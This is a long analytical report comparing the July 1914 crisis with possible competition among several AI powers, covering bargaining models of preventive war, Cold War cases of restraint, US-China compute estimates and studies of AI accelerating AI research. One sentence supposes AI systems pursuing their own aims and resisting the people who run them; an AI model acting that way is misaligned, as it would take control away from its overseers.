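# Whether competition among several AI powers would be destabilized by preventive attack and entangling alliances

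## The question, the case of 1914 and the AI powers of today

In a multipolar AI world, three or more states or companies would hold advanced artificial intelligence of roughly equal strength. Some people who fear a concentration of power think this is the safer outcome. They most want to avoid a single holder of decisive capability, meaning AI powerful enough to let its holder overpower or coerce all rivals. They argue that several parties with comparable systems will check one another, because any one that grows too ambitious will face the rest together.

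Europe before 1914 is the standard counterexample to the idea that several powers can keep one another in check. Six great powers (Austria-Hungary, France, Germany, Great Britain, Italy and Russia) did so for decades, but five of them went to war within six weeks of the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. Pessimists about a multipolar AI world expect something similar. A power that saw a rival pulling ahead would have a motive to strike while it still could, probably by sabotage. Allies would drag one another into the conflict, and fast technology would leave leaders little time to think. This dispute matters to governments that share models or computing capacity widely so that nobody can dominate, because they rely on the resulting balance to hold. If the pessimists are right, sharing would reduce the danger of domination but create a danger of war.

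### The basic terms

A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no state can dominate the others. States maintain it by arming or by joining forces against the strongest. On 30 July 1914, for example, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, refused to promise Germany neutrality because a beaten France might "become subordinate to German policy" (Martel 2014, *The month that changed the world*). His refusal was a step toward fighting. Balancing can protect states' independence through war, so expecting it to bring peace requires assuming that the would-be dominator will foresee the resistance and hold back. German leaders in 1914 did not foresee it, and thought British neutrality possible and even likely (Annika Mombauer, *July Crisis 1914*, in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online).

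Polarity is the number of great powers among which strength is divided. A bipolar system has two roughly matched powers, as in the Cold War, and a multipolar system has three or more, as in Europe before 1914. *Assumption Testing* (2023), a paper from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, adds that a multipolar system may be balanced or unbalanced. It is unbalanced when a few states are clearly stronger than the rest. Some scholars use numerical thresholds, calling a system unipolar if one state holds half of all power resources, bipolar if two hold half between them, and multipolar if it takes three or more to reach half. Most rely on informal judgment instead, and their results are inconsistent. For example, three analyses of 1919 reached three different answers.

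The same paper finds that more wars occur in multipolar periods, but that they tend to be civil wars and small conflicts rather than wars between great powers. This gives the optimists limited support. Nearly all of recorded history has been multipolar, so scholars have few other systems to compare with it.

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe and provoke them to respond. For instance, a country that builds railways to its border for defence can also use them to invade. The dilemma is worst when the offence-defence balance favours offence, meaning that technology and geography make attacking easier and cheaper than defending.

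Preventive and preemptive attacks are different kinds of first strike, though people often confuse them. A state makes a preventive attack when it could wait but expects to be weaker relative to the target later. For example, it might bomb a neighbour's half-built weapons factory years before the factory could produce a weapon. A state makes a preemptive attack when it believes the other side is about to strike, as when an air force hits enemy bombers that it thinks are preparing to take off.

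In principle, a rising state could remove the preventive motive by promising to behave well once it is strong. But a peaceful deal of this kind fails if the state cannot bind itself to keep it later, which is called a commitment problem. Grey made a similar offer on the same 30 July. If the crisis passed, he would work for an arrangement assuring Germany that Britain, France and Russia would pursue no hostile policy against it. Germany had no way to hold three governments to such an assurance five years later.

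### From Sarajevo to a general war

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and his wife, Sophie, in Sarajevo. Members of a secret society of Serbian officers had helped arm the conspirators, although the Serbian government had not sanctioned the plot. The murder triggered the crisis but does not by itself illustrate either preventive attack or entangling alliances. It set Austria-Hungary, a great power, against its small neighbour Serbia, and the great powers had usually settled such crises by conference and mediation.

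Austria-Hungary's leaders wanted a reckoning with Serbia but had to consider Russia, which saw itself as protector of the Slavic peoples. On 5 July their envoy, Count Hoyos, arrived in Berlin to find out whether Germany would support them. Kaiser Wilhelm II promised full support, even if war with Russia followed. This "blank cheque" shows how an alliance can widen a conflict. Chain-ganging means being drawn into an ally's war because the ally's defeat would leave one too weak to be safe. Germany felt encircled by Russia and France and badly needed Austria-Hungary as an ally. It is disputed whether the term fits Germany, since its government also urged Austria-Hungary on.

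At a council of ministers in Vienna on 7 July, the foreign minister, Count Berchtold, made a plainly preventive argument for dealing with Serbia. He wanted to halt a development, "which we would not be able to do later". The ministers understood that Russia might fight. Leaders in Berlin similarly feared the growth of Russia's army and railways.

Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia at 6 p.m. on 23 July, with forty-eight hours to reply. Its ministers had written the ultimatum to be unacceptable and had held it back until the French president had left St Petersburg by ship, so that France and Russia could not settle their response face to face. The shortage of time to decide was therefore partly deliberate. Serbia agreed to almost everything, but the Austrian envoy had orders to break off relations whatever the answer, and Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July.

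Russia's response is the clearest case of a security dilemma in the sequence. On 25 July its government decided on preparatory military measures, which began the next day. Tsar Nicholas II later told Wilhelm that these were purely a defence against Austria's preparations. When Wilhelm learned on the morning of 30 July that the measures were five days old, he concluded that the tsar had "secretly mobilized behind my back" and refused to mediate any further. That afternoon the Russian foreign minister persuaded Nicholas that war was almost inevitable, and at 5 p.m. the government decreed general mobilization, the calling up of the whole army.

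On 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stand down and gave France eighteen hours to say whether it would stay neutral. The same afternoon, Martel writes, the Austrian chief of staff telephoned Berlin and suggested what sounds like a way out, that Russia and Austria could both mobilize along their frontier and wait. The idea terrified Helmuth von Moltke, his German counterpart, whose war plan did not allow for waiting. The German chancellor had already declared that "mobilization means war".

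These last days illustrate crisis instability, the condition in which each side gains by striking first if it expects war, so that fear of an attack can cause one. (In the nuclear age the usual remedy is second-strike capability, forces that could still retaliate after a surprise attack.) On 1 August, in Martel's account, the French chief of staff threatened to resign unless the government mobilized, warning that France was already two days behind. Germany mobilized at 5 p.m. and declared war on Russia. But the incentive to strike first was stronger in some countries than in others. The French cabinet kept its troops ten kilometres back from the German frontier, at some military disadvantage, so that nobody could take France for the aggressor.

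Britain hesitated longest. Its cabinet refused on 31 July to promise France support, and the next day Grey told the French ambassador that France must decide without counting on British help. The hesitation shows the temptation of buck-passing, which means leaving other states to stop a common threat. On 3 August Germany declared war on France, and Grey warned the House of Commons, as Martel reports, against western Europe "falling under the domination of a single Power". German troops entered neutral Belgium on 4 August. Britain demanded an assurance by midnight that Germany would respect Belgian neutrality, according to the official notice in Royal Irish's *Britain Declares War on Germany*, and went to war when none came. Britain's entry was the balance of power in operation. Britain had no part in the Franco-Russian alliance and, as Grey told the Commons, did not even know its terms, while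 Italy, a formal ally of Germany and Austria-Hungary, stayed out of the war.

Historians disagree about the causes. Mombauer argues that leaders in Vienna and Berlin deliberately created the crisis, whereas Christopher Clark, quoted in the 1914-1918-online article, implicates every major actor. For the comparison with AI, the years before 1914 matter nearly as much as that summer. The same powers, with much the same alliances, had avoided war several times before, and some historians hold that the alliances generally restrained war. July 1914 can show how a multipolar system breaks down, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a breakdown is, because people study it precisely because the peace failed.

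### The holders of AI power in late 2026

American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the strongest public AI models. Chinese developers are some months behind, though observers disagree on how many. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter issue from the end of November, estimates the American lead at nine months, up from three to six. Parekh links the change to new American curbs on smuggled Nvidia chips, on Nvidia chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Two months earlier, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, had placed China "at the frontier of the global model race", citing the openly released models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.

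The gap in computing capacity is far greater. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI sites, which the chipmaker Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimated from the units' cooling capacity how much power the computers could draw, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put the site's computing capacity at about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick, or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of the range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

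Horinger is only one site, but Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Chip production figures also suggest that China is behind. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. These figures don't measure either country's total computing power, since Nvidia sells to many countries and Chinese developers have also used Nvidia chips.

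China looks stronger on other measures. Counting data centres of every kind, Everlyn and colleagues put US capacity at 56 gigawatts and China's at over 24, a ratio of just over two to one. They also report that published estimates of the Chinese figure differ by a factor of fifteen. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, point out that China is building power plants on a vast scale, which could help it narrow the gap.

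So China trails by months in models, by about two to one in data centres, and by roughly twenty-five to one in the output of its main chip designer. Whether it is a peer depends on which of these counts as "AI power". The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, whom the Stimson Center paper quotes, held that a state vastly outmatched in any one element of power cannot be a great power. If computing capacity is such an element, applying Waltz's test strictly would leave only one AI power among states today, while comparing models would give two. A third is hard to find on any of these measures. Everlyn and colleagues put all of Asia and the Pacific outside China at about 15 gigawatts, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa together at about 14.

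"Several roughly matched powers" therefore describes the leading American companies fairly well, but it would fit states only if China closed the gap in chips and at least one more country joined the front rank. Parts of the pessimistic case do not depend on that happening. A preventive motive or a security dilemma can arise between just two powers, even unequal ones. Chain-ganging requires allies strong enough to matter.

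A "power" could be a state, a company or an AI system. States are the obvious candidates, because they have armies, make treaties and can declare war, and the terms used to describe 1914 apply to them. Companies own most of the leading models, but governments can regulate them or seize their data centres, and a company that sabotaged a competitor would be committing a crime rather than an act of war. AI systems would count as powers in their own right only if they pursued their own aims and could resist the people who run them. It is also unclear what an attack on an AI system would have to destroy, since operators can copy it from one machine to another.

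## How an expected decline can make attack rational

Count Berchtold argued that Austria-Hungary had to deal with Serbia while it still could. This does not fully explain a war, because it covers only the attacker. The rising side also loses by a war, especially while it is still weak, so it ought to be willing to make concessions to avoid one. An explanation of a preventive war must also show why the two sides could not agree on concessions.

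### The puzzle of a war that both sides could avoid

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked more generally why states fight when both would do better under a deal. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each 20. Each then expects 50 − 20 = 30 from war, so both would do better under any division that gives each more than 30, such as 50 to 50 or 65 to 35. Making one side much stronger shifts the range of acceptable deals but does not eliminate it. If one state has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 70 from war and its rival expects −10, so both would do better if the stronger state took 80 and the rival kept 20.

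Showing that a government expected to gain from a war therefore explains little, because it could have gained as much from a deal without fighting. Fearon argues that an explanation must show what kept the leaders from finding such a deal or trusting it. Neither the absence of a world government nor the ordinary argument from decline is enough to explain that.

Fearon considers three reasons why even rational leaders might go to war. The first is private information. Leaders know their own strength and determination better than their rivals do, and they gain by exaggerating both, so a rival may disbelieve a true warning and offer too little. The second is that some prizes, such as a throne, may be impossible to divide. The third is the commitment problem.

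*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) reduces the list to two by treating indivisibility as a commitment problem. States that want the same indivisible prize could avoid a war by drawing lots for it, with odds equal to their chances of winning that war. Powell argues that the loser of the draw would have no reason to accept the result and could still fight.

Powell also doubts that bluff and ignorance can explain all the remaining cases. If they did, war should become less likely as each side learns about the other. Yet many civil wars continue for years after the two sides have come to know each other well, and Britain moved closer to war in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

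### From a shift in power to a war

A simple example shows how a coming shift in power can remove the bargain. Two states divide a prize, such as influence over a region or the revenue from it, that is worth 1 every year, forever. The declining state would win a war with probability p₁ if it fought now and with a lower probability, p₂, from next year on. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize forever. Fighting costs the declining state cD and the rising state cR, measured in years of the prize. Both states value each year's prize at δ times the previous year's, where δ is between 0 and 1. The whole stream is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ) today, which is 10 if δ = 0.9.

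With p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.2 and costs of 1 each, the declining state expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 if it fights now, and the rising state expects 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. Together they get 8 out of a possible 10, because fighting wastes the other 2. Both would prefer a 60–40 split in every year, which would give them 6 and 4.

A year later, the rising state would win a war with probability 0.8, so it could expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 from fighting, while the 60–40 split would give it only 4. It would then have reason to demand a new division, and no court or police force could enforce the old one. The declining state can therefore expect at most 10 − 7 = 3 from next year on, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 today. Even if the rising state hands over the entire prize this year, peace gives the declining state 1 + 2.7 = 3.7, against 5 from war. The declining state therefore attacks, even though both states would prefer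 a lasting 60–40 split to war.

The same steps give a general condition:

1. Fighting now gives the declining state p₁/(1 − δ) − cD.
2. Fighting next year would give the rising state (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − cR, and it will accept no less than this in peace.
3. Subtracting that from the whole stream leaves the declining state at most p₂/(1 − δ) + cR from next year on.
4. The best peace that the rising state can credibly promise today is therefore worth 1 + δ[p₂/(1 − δ) + cR].

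No bargain can prevent war if the amount in step 1 is larger than the amount in step 4. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives:

p₁ − δp₂ > (1 − δ)(1 + cD + δcR)

A larger fall in the declining state's chances raises the left side, and higher costs of war raise the right side. Three cases, all with δ = 0.9, show how the two sides compare.

| Chance of winning, now and later | Cost to each state | War now is worth | Best credible peace is worth | Condition | Result |
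|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, then 0.2 | 1 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 0.42 > 0.29 | War |
| 0.6, then 0.5 | 1 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 0.15 < 0.29 | Peace |
| 0.6, then 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 0.42 < 1.05 | Peace |

When the fall is small, the rising state would expect only 4 from a later war. The 60–40 split already gives it that much, so the split holds. When war costs 5, the rising state becomes just as strong as in the warlike case but would expect only 3 from fighting. Its promise is credible because it would gain nothing by breaking it.

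A decline that leads to war when it happens in one year can pass peacefully when it takes four. Suppose the declining state's chances still fall from 0.6 to 0.2, with costs of 1, but drop by only 0.1 a year. The rising state then has time to make larger concessions. It can give up the whole prize for four years and 0.3 of it every year after that, and would never do better by going to war. These concessions are worth about 5.4 to the declining state, slightly more than the 5 it expects from attacking.

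Doubt about the decline also favours waiting. Suppose the one-year fall to 0.2 has only an even chance of happening, and the odds otherwise stay at 0.6. The best credible peace is then worth 5.5, and the declining state does not attack. With these numbers, it attacks only if it thinks the fall is more than about 64% likely.

### What the model assumes

The formula follows from a general condition in Powell's paper if war causes a single, one-time loss. In Powell's own example, war instead permanently destroys a fraction of the prize. If that fraction is a fifth, very patient states fight over any fall in the chance of winning of more than 25 percentage points. Powell also assumes that the declining state gets the best terms its rival can credibly promise. Fearon assumes instead that the rising state, once strong, makes a final demand that the other side is barely willing to accept.

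Because of this difference, Fearon's condition for war in the notation used here is p₁ − δp₂ > (1 − δ)(1 + (1 − δ)cD), which lowers the threshold in the first two cases from 0.29 to 0.11. The small fall, at 0.15, now leads to war too. Higher costs also give less protection, because a state that would lose more from war has to accept worse terms later. With costs of 5 and the large fall, the declining state expects exactly 1 from either fighting or peace. The danger of a modest decline therefore depends partly on how hard a bargain the rising state would drive.

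Both versions leave out a lot. They treat each state as a single person who knows the odds of winning and the losses war would bring, and they assume that victory is permanent. Germany's defeat in 1918 kept it weak for less than twenty years, and an attack that only delays a rival is worth less than the formula implies. Surprisingly, patience can also make war more attractive. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes even the small fall lead to war, because the losses from war come once while the gains from victory continue forever and are barely discounted. The figures illustrate the mechanism but can't be used to predict when a real government would attack.

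In Fearon's model, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect to be invaded. Fearon's example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, even if it went on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but control of so much oil would have given it great leverage over American policy. The declining state also does not have to misjudge its rival or think it wicked. In the model, both sides understand each other perfectly, and they fight partly because they agree about which side is gaining power.

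A rising state that sees the danger has one way to avoid attack, which is to give away some of its future strength. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation" as an example. A power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains, which reduced their reason to attack it. But this works only when states can reliably transfer the sources of power.

Sometimes a concession makes the side that receives it stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they believed he would use the islands to press them for more, and the Winter War followed. In Powell's analysis, such demands need not end in war if each concession changes the military balance only slightly, because the stronger side can then take a little at a time. The danger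 arises when a single concession would shift the balance sharply, as when a small piece of land includes the only mountain pass.

Powell also describes how war can start without any shift in power. A state may prefer to fight if deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it once.

### Germany in 1914

German leaders expected Russia to finish enlarging its army and building railways toward its western frontier in about 1917. The railways mattered because the German war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could deploy its full strength. If Russia could mobilize faster, the plan might fail altogether, so Germany's chances could drop abruptly.

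Moltke, the German chief of staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable, and the sooner the better. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled Moltke saying in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was more pessimistic than warlike. In his assistant Kurt Riezler's diary for 7 July 1914, he remarks that the future belongs to Russia, which keeps growing and weighs on Germany like a nightmare. Later in the war he conceded to a liberal politician that it had been, in a certain sense, a preventive war. Neither Jagow's account nor the diary is perfect evidence, because Jagow was relying on memory and historians suspect that Riezler rewrote his July entries.

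The commitment problem fits these fears well. Austria-Hungary and Russia had conflicting interests in the Balkans, and leaders in Vienna and Berlin thought a bolder Russian policy there could break up the Austro-Hungarian empire. Fearon points out that Russia could, in principle, have promised restraint in exchange for being left alone. But a stronger Russia would have been drawn to pursue a somewhat more aggressive policy, whatever its intentions in 1914, and Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with it. Because the promise was plainly unenforceable, it was not worth proposing.

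The model explains the decisions of July 1914 less well. Fearon thinks German leaders hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would let Austria-Hungary have its way, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to attack Russia before Germany's position declined. On this reading, fear of decline made German leaders much more willing to risk war, and bluff and misjudgment then helped cause it. Fearon cites the political scientist Jack Levy for the point that the preventive motive is rarely enough to cause a war by itself.

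In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg and Dale Copeland disagree about how much the preventive motive explains the outbreak of war. Trachtenberg accepts that Germany was fighting a preventive war but finds similar thinking among Russian and French leaders, so he does not think the motive makes Germany chiefly responsible. Copeland, who elsewhere ties the danger of preventive war to the number of great powers, thinks the resemblance is superficial. He argues that Russia and France would have preferred peace and mobilized only because they expected war within days. Germany, in his view, preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because this might be its last good chance.

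Stephen Schuker agrees with Copeland that Germany's governing elite was the only one that looked for an excuse to strike first, but he doubts that it had anything to prevent. German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army and railways. He argues that they would have needed more than a vague threat at some indefinite future time to call the war "preventive".

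This objection only partly answers Fearon's version of the argument. Russia's growth could have hurt Germany and Austria-Hungary badly even if Russia had no plan to attack. But Schuker is right that the loss was uncertain, and a government that treats a possible decline as a certain one will attack when it should wait. Robert Jervis, who introduces the exchange, thinks Germany had reason to worry about a rearmed Russia but that better policies might have dealt with the problem.

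The destruction that war threatened is also hard to reconcile with the model. Schuker holds that German leaders knew their moves could destroy civilization. If they did, waiting would ordinarily have been the rational choice, unless they thought decline would be nearly as bad. A belief that war would be short and successful could also explain their choice, but then false optimism would account for much of it.

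Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a preventive war. Some scholars call a war preventive if anyone in the attacking government had a preventive motive. Vasquez, in *Was the First World War a preventive war?* (2014), requires that motive to be the primary cause, with any others absent or clearly subordinate. He applies this test to individual German decision-makers, then bases another explanation on Austria-Hungary's conflict with Serbia. Germany's decision for war in 1914 easily meets the looser definition, but it meets the stricter one only if Copeland is right about what German leaders wanted most, and the evidence for that remains disputed.

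### When the motive was there and no attack came

Looking only at 1914 would make the motive seem stronger than it is. Mulligan (2014), in *Restraints on preventive war before 1914*, examines four occasions between 1871 and 1913 when leaders considered preventive war and rejected it:

- the "War in Sight" crisis of 1875, when German leaders were alarmed by France's military recovery;
- the years 1886 to 1888, when German and Austrian staff officers wanted to attack France and Russia;
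- the First Moroccan Crisis of 1905–06, between Germany and France;
- 1911, when the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, demanded a war against Italy.

Mulligan finds this restraint surprising, because conditions favoured preventive war. Six great powers were gaining and losing strength relative to one another, and they published their military plans and budgets years ahead. A government could see its decline coming, as the model requires.

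The Moroccan crisis is especially hard to explain by preventive motives alone. Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so it could have given France little help. On military odds alone, 1905 was a better year for Germany to fight than 1914. In 1875, Britain and Russia helped restrain Germany by making clear in Berlin that they opposed another attack on France. Attacking is riskier when a third power might join the victim, which is how the optimists expect a multipolar system to work. In 1911, the restraint came from inside the Austro-Hungarian government, where Conrad's civilian opponents prevailed and the emperor dismissed him.

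Britain and France also refrained from attacking Germany in the mid-1930s, while it was rearming and still comparatively weak. Mulligan cites an article by Norrin Ripsman and Levy on why that preventive war never happened. Powell's account of the decade suggests that this was partly because the two governments were deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims and made growing concessions in the hope of satisfying him. By the time they were sure they could not, their best opportunity to attack had passed.

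The United States faced the question twice in the nuclear age. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American officials could foresee the end of their nuclear advantage, and some publicly argued for striking first. NSC 68, a policy paper of April 1950, considered and rejected the idea. It argued that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. By early 1955, Dwight Eisenhower's government had ruled out preventive war in its basic security policy.

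China's programme looked like an easier target, since China had no bomb and had fallen out with Moscow. In July 1963 John F. Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about limiting it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a weapon than attack it unprovoked, and China tested one the next month. A State Department study had already concluded that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power. In the model's terms, the argument for attacking the Soviet Union failed mainly because the expected losses from war were too high, and the argument for attacking China failed mainly because the expected shift in power was too small. The formula does not include the moral objection to attacking.

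Some governments have bombed a rival's nuclear sites, so states do not always show restraint. Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably arose from "windows" (temporary advantages that a state expects to lose) or from false beliefs about them. Not all of these wars required a deliberate decision to attack early. A declining state may rush its diplomacy and blunder, or give up on negotiation because it expects its rival to break any agreement later. The count does not show how often a shift in power leads to war, because it leaves out the shifts that passed peacefully.

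Van Evera also argues that large windows are rare and that governments often imagine them or exaggerate their size. If so, leaders' beliefs about the balance of power matter more than the actual balance. A state that isn't rising quickly can still be in danger of preventive attack if a frightened rival thinks it is.

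## Whether a rival's AI lead would give a state reason to attack

Falling behind in AI could in principle weaken a country so much, and so quickly, that it would have reason to attack first, but nobody has yet seen a country weakened this way. Any estimate of the danger therefore depends on forecasts about the technology and guesses about what governments would do when frightened.

### Four variables and two findings

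Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They assumed that rapid progress would continue and asked what would follow politically, without trying to settle whether engineers can build AGI.

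The work later appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes its four variables in his newsletter (Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*):

1. **The expected shift in power.** A large, fast and lasting shift gives more reason to attack than a small or temporary one.
2. **The effectiveness of an attack.** Destroying a rival's programme is worth more than delaying it by a few months.
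3. **The cost of an attack,** including retaliation and the chance of a wider war.
4. **How inevitable conflict seems.** Leaders may expect the rival, once stronger, to fight them or to make excessive demands.

The bargaining model holds the fourth variable fixed by assuming that a rising state always uses its new strength to demand more. Governments do not always expect this. The United States did not bomb British or French nuclear sites when those countries were building their first weapons, because it did not expect to fight either of them.

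On this account, the danger of preventive attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", and expect whoever gets it first to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, as most technologies have, a state that is behind may think it has time to catch up. States can also make attacks less effective by spreading their computing across many hardened data centres.

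Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which these pressures could lead to war. They judged from these scenarios, not from measured frequencies, that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

The four variables suggest an explanation for the second finding, which may seem odd because the state without AGI has more to fear. Suppose one country has AGI and a rival is a year behind. The leading country has used the technology, so it knows what it would lose if the rival caught up. It may also be able to use AGI in the attack, for example to find weaknesses in the rival's networks, while the rival has no AGI to hit back with. By contrast, a country trying to prevent a monopoly must decide before anyone knows what AGI can do, and it must attack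 the state that is ahead.

Instead of attacking, the country that is behind could also let the leader do the expensive work and then copy it. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, suggests in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that China might choose this course. Its leaders might expect to put AGI to better use than the Americans who invented it, in which case an attack would destroy something they hoped to acquire.

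Without these differences, the two motives would be nearly equal. In the bargaining model, with war costs of 1 for each side, a leader whose chance of winning might fall from 90% to 50% attacks if it thinks the fall is more than 56% likely. A country whose chance might fall from 50% to 10% attacks if it thinks the fall is more than 67% likely. The larger difference is probably that the leader can be surer of what it stands to lose.

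When several powers hold comparable AI, none has a monopoly to preserve, so the likelier kind of attack cannot happen. This supports the optimists, but only while the powers stay level. If one pulled ahead, it might attack the others while its monopoly lasted. Several holders could also defend a shared lead against a newcomer. In 1963 Kennedy sounded out Khrushchev about the two strongest nuclear powers doing something similar by limiting China's nuclear programme.

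Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote a chapter on arms control for the same collection, expect the major powers to reach each AI milestone at nearly the same time. They add that the leading state would be unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last, so it would have less reason to gamble on it. If they are right, there may never be an AI monopoly worth fighting for.

### The case for a large and sudden shift

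Those who expect a larger shift point first to AI's role in AI research. If AI systems speed up the development of better ones, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, and a small lead may become a large one. In the extreme case, called an "intelligence explosion", AI would quickly improve itself far beyond human ability.

The best current evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating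 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the estimated pace of progress ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to progress on messier work.

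METR agreed in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

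The motive for a preventive attack, though, depends more on the difference in the rivals' speed of AI progress than on the speed itself. Suppose the United States leads China by nine months, as Parekh estimates. If American developers worked at double speed for a year while Chinese developers kept to the old pace, the lead would grow to twenty-one months of progress at that pace. If both countries doubled their speed, the lead would still be nine months of progress at the old pace, but China could cover it in four and a half months. METR's study covers only one American company, so it cannot show which of these is happening.

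A lead in AI would frighten a rival most if it threatened the rival's nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in a podcast by Luisa Rodriguez, argue that AI capable of undermining nuclear deterrence could give a state unrivalled power to coerce others. An attacker might use AI to remove an enemy's second-strike capability, either by locating and destroying all of its nuclear weapons or by building a missile defence that could stop any that survived.

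*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, starts from the premise that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns that a state that thought a rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent might feel compelled to strike first, even on incomplete information. He calls this preemptive war, but in this report's terms it is preventive, because the rival is not yet about to attack. He points out that the Cold War powers took years to develop the ideas and habits that kept them from fighting, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

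### Fearon's reply

James Fearon, who set out the commitment problem in 1995, doubts that AI could cause such a shift between nuclear powers. In his chapter of the 2025 collection, he argues that AGI would do little to help a country conquer a nuclear-armed one. He uses "AGI" for anything from current models to superintelligence, so his argument does not assume that AI progress will stop soon.

Fearon begins by noting that before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's cities. Its safety therefore depended on the size of its forces, which depended on its population and wealth. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States, 2% of China's and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion by either. If advantages that large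 are not enough to overcome a nuclear deterrent, an economic boom driven by AI would not be enough either.

AGI could change this only by making possible a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a defence that stopped nearly all of them. A first strike would have to hit submarines, truck-mounted launchers, bombers and buried weapons stores at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. A small failure rate could be disastrous, since an attack that destroyed 99% of 300 warheads would leave three. Fearon does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the odds, because there are no data on such attacks.

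The defender can also make the task harder by deploying decoys, hiding weapons on the seabed, or making some decisions by coin toss. AGI could not predict the toss without information it would not have. Fearon cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors to find every real target may be impossible for any computer.

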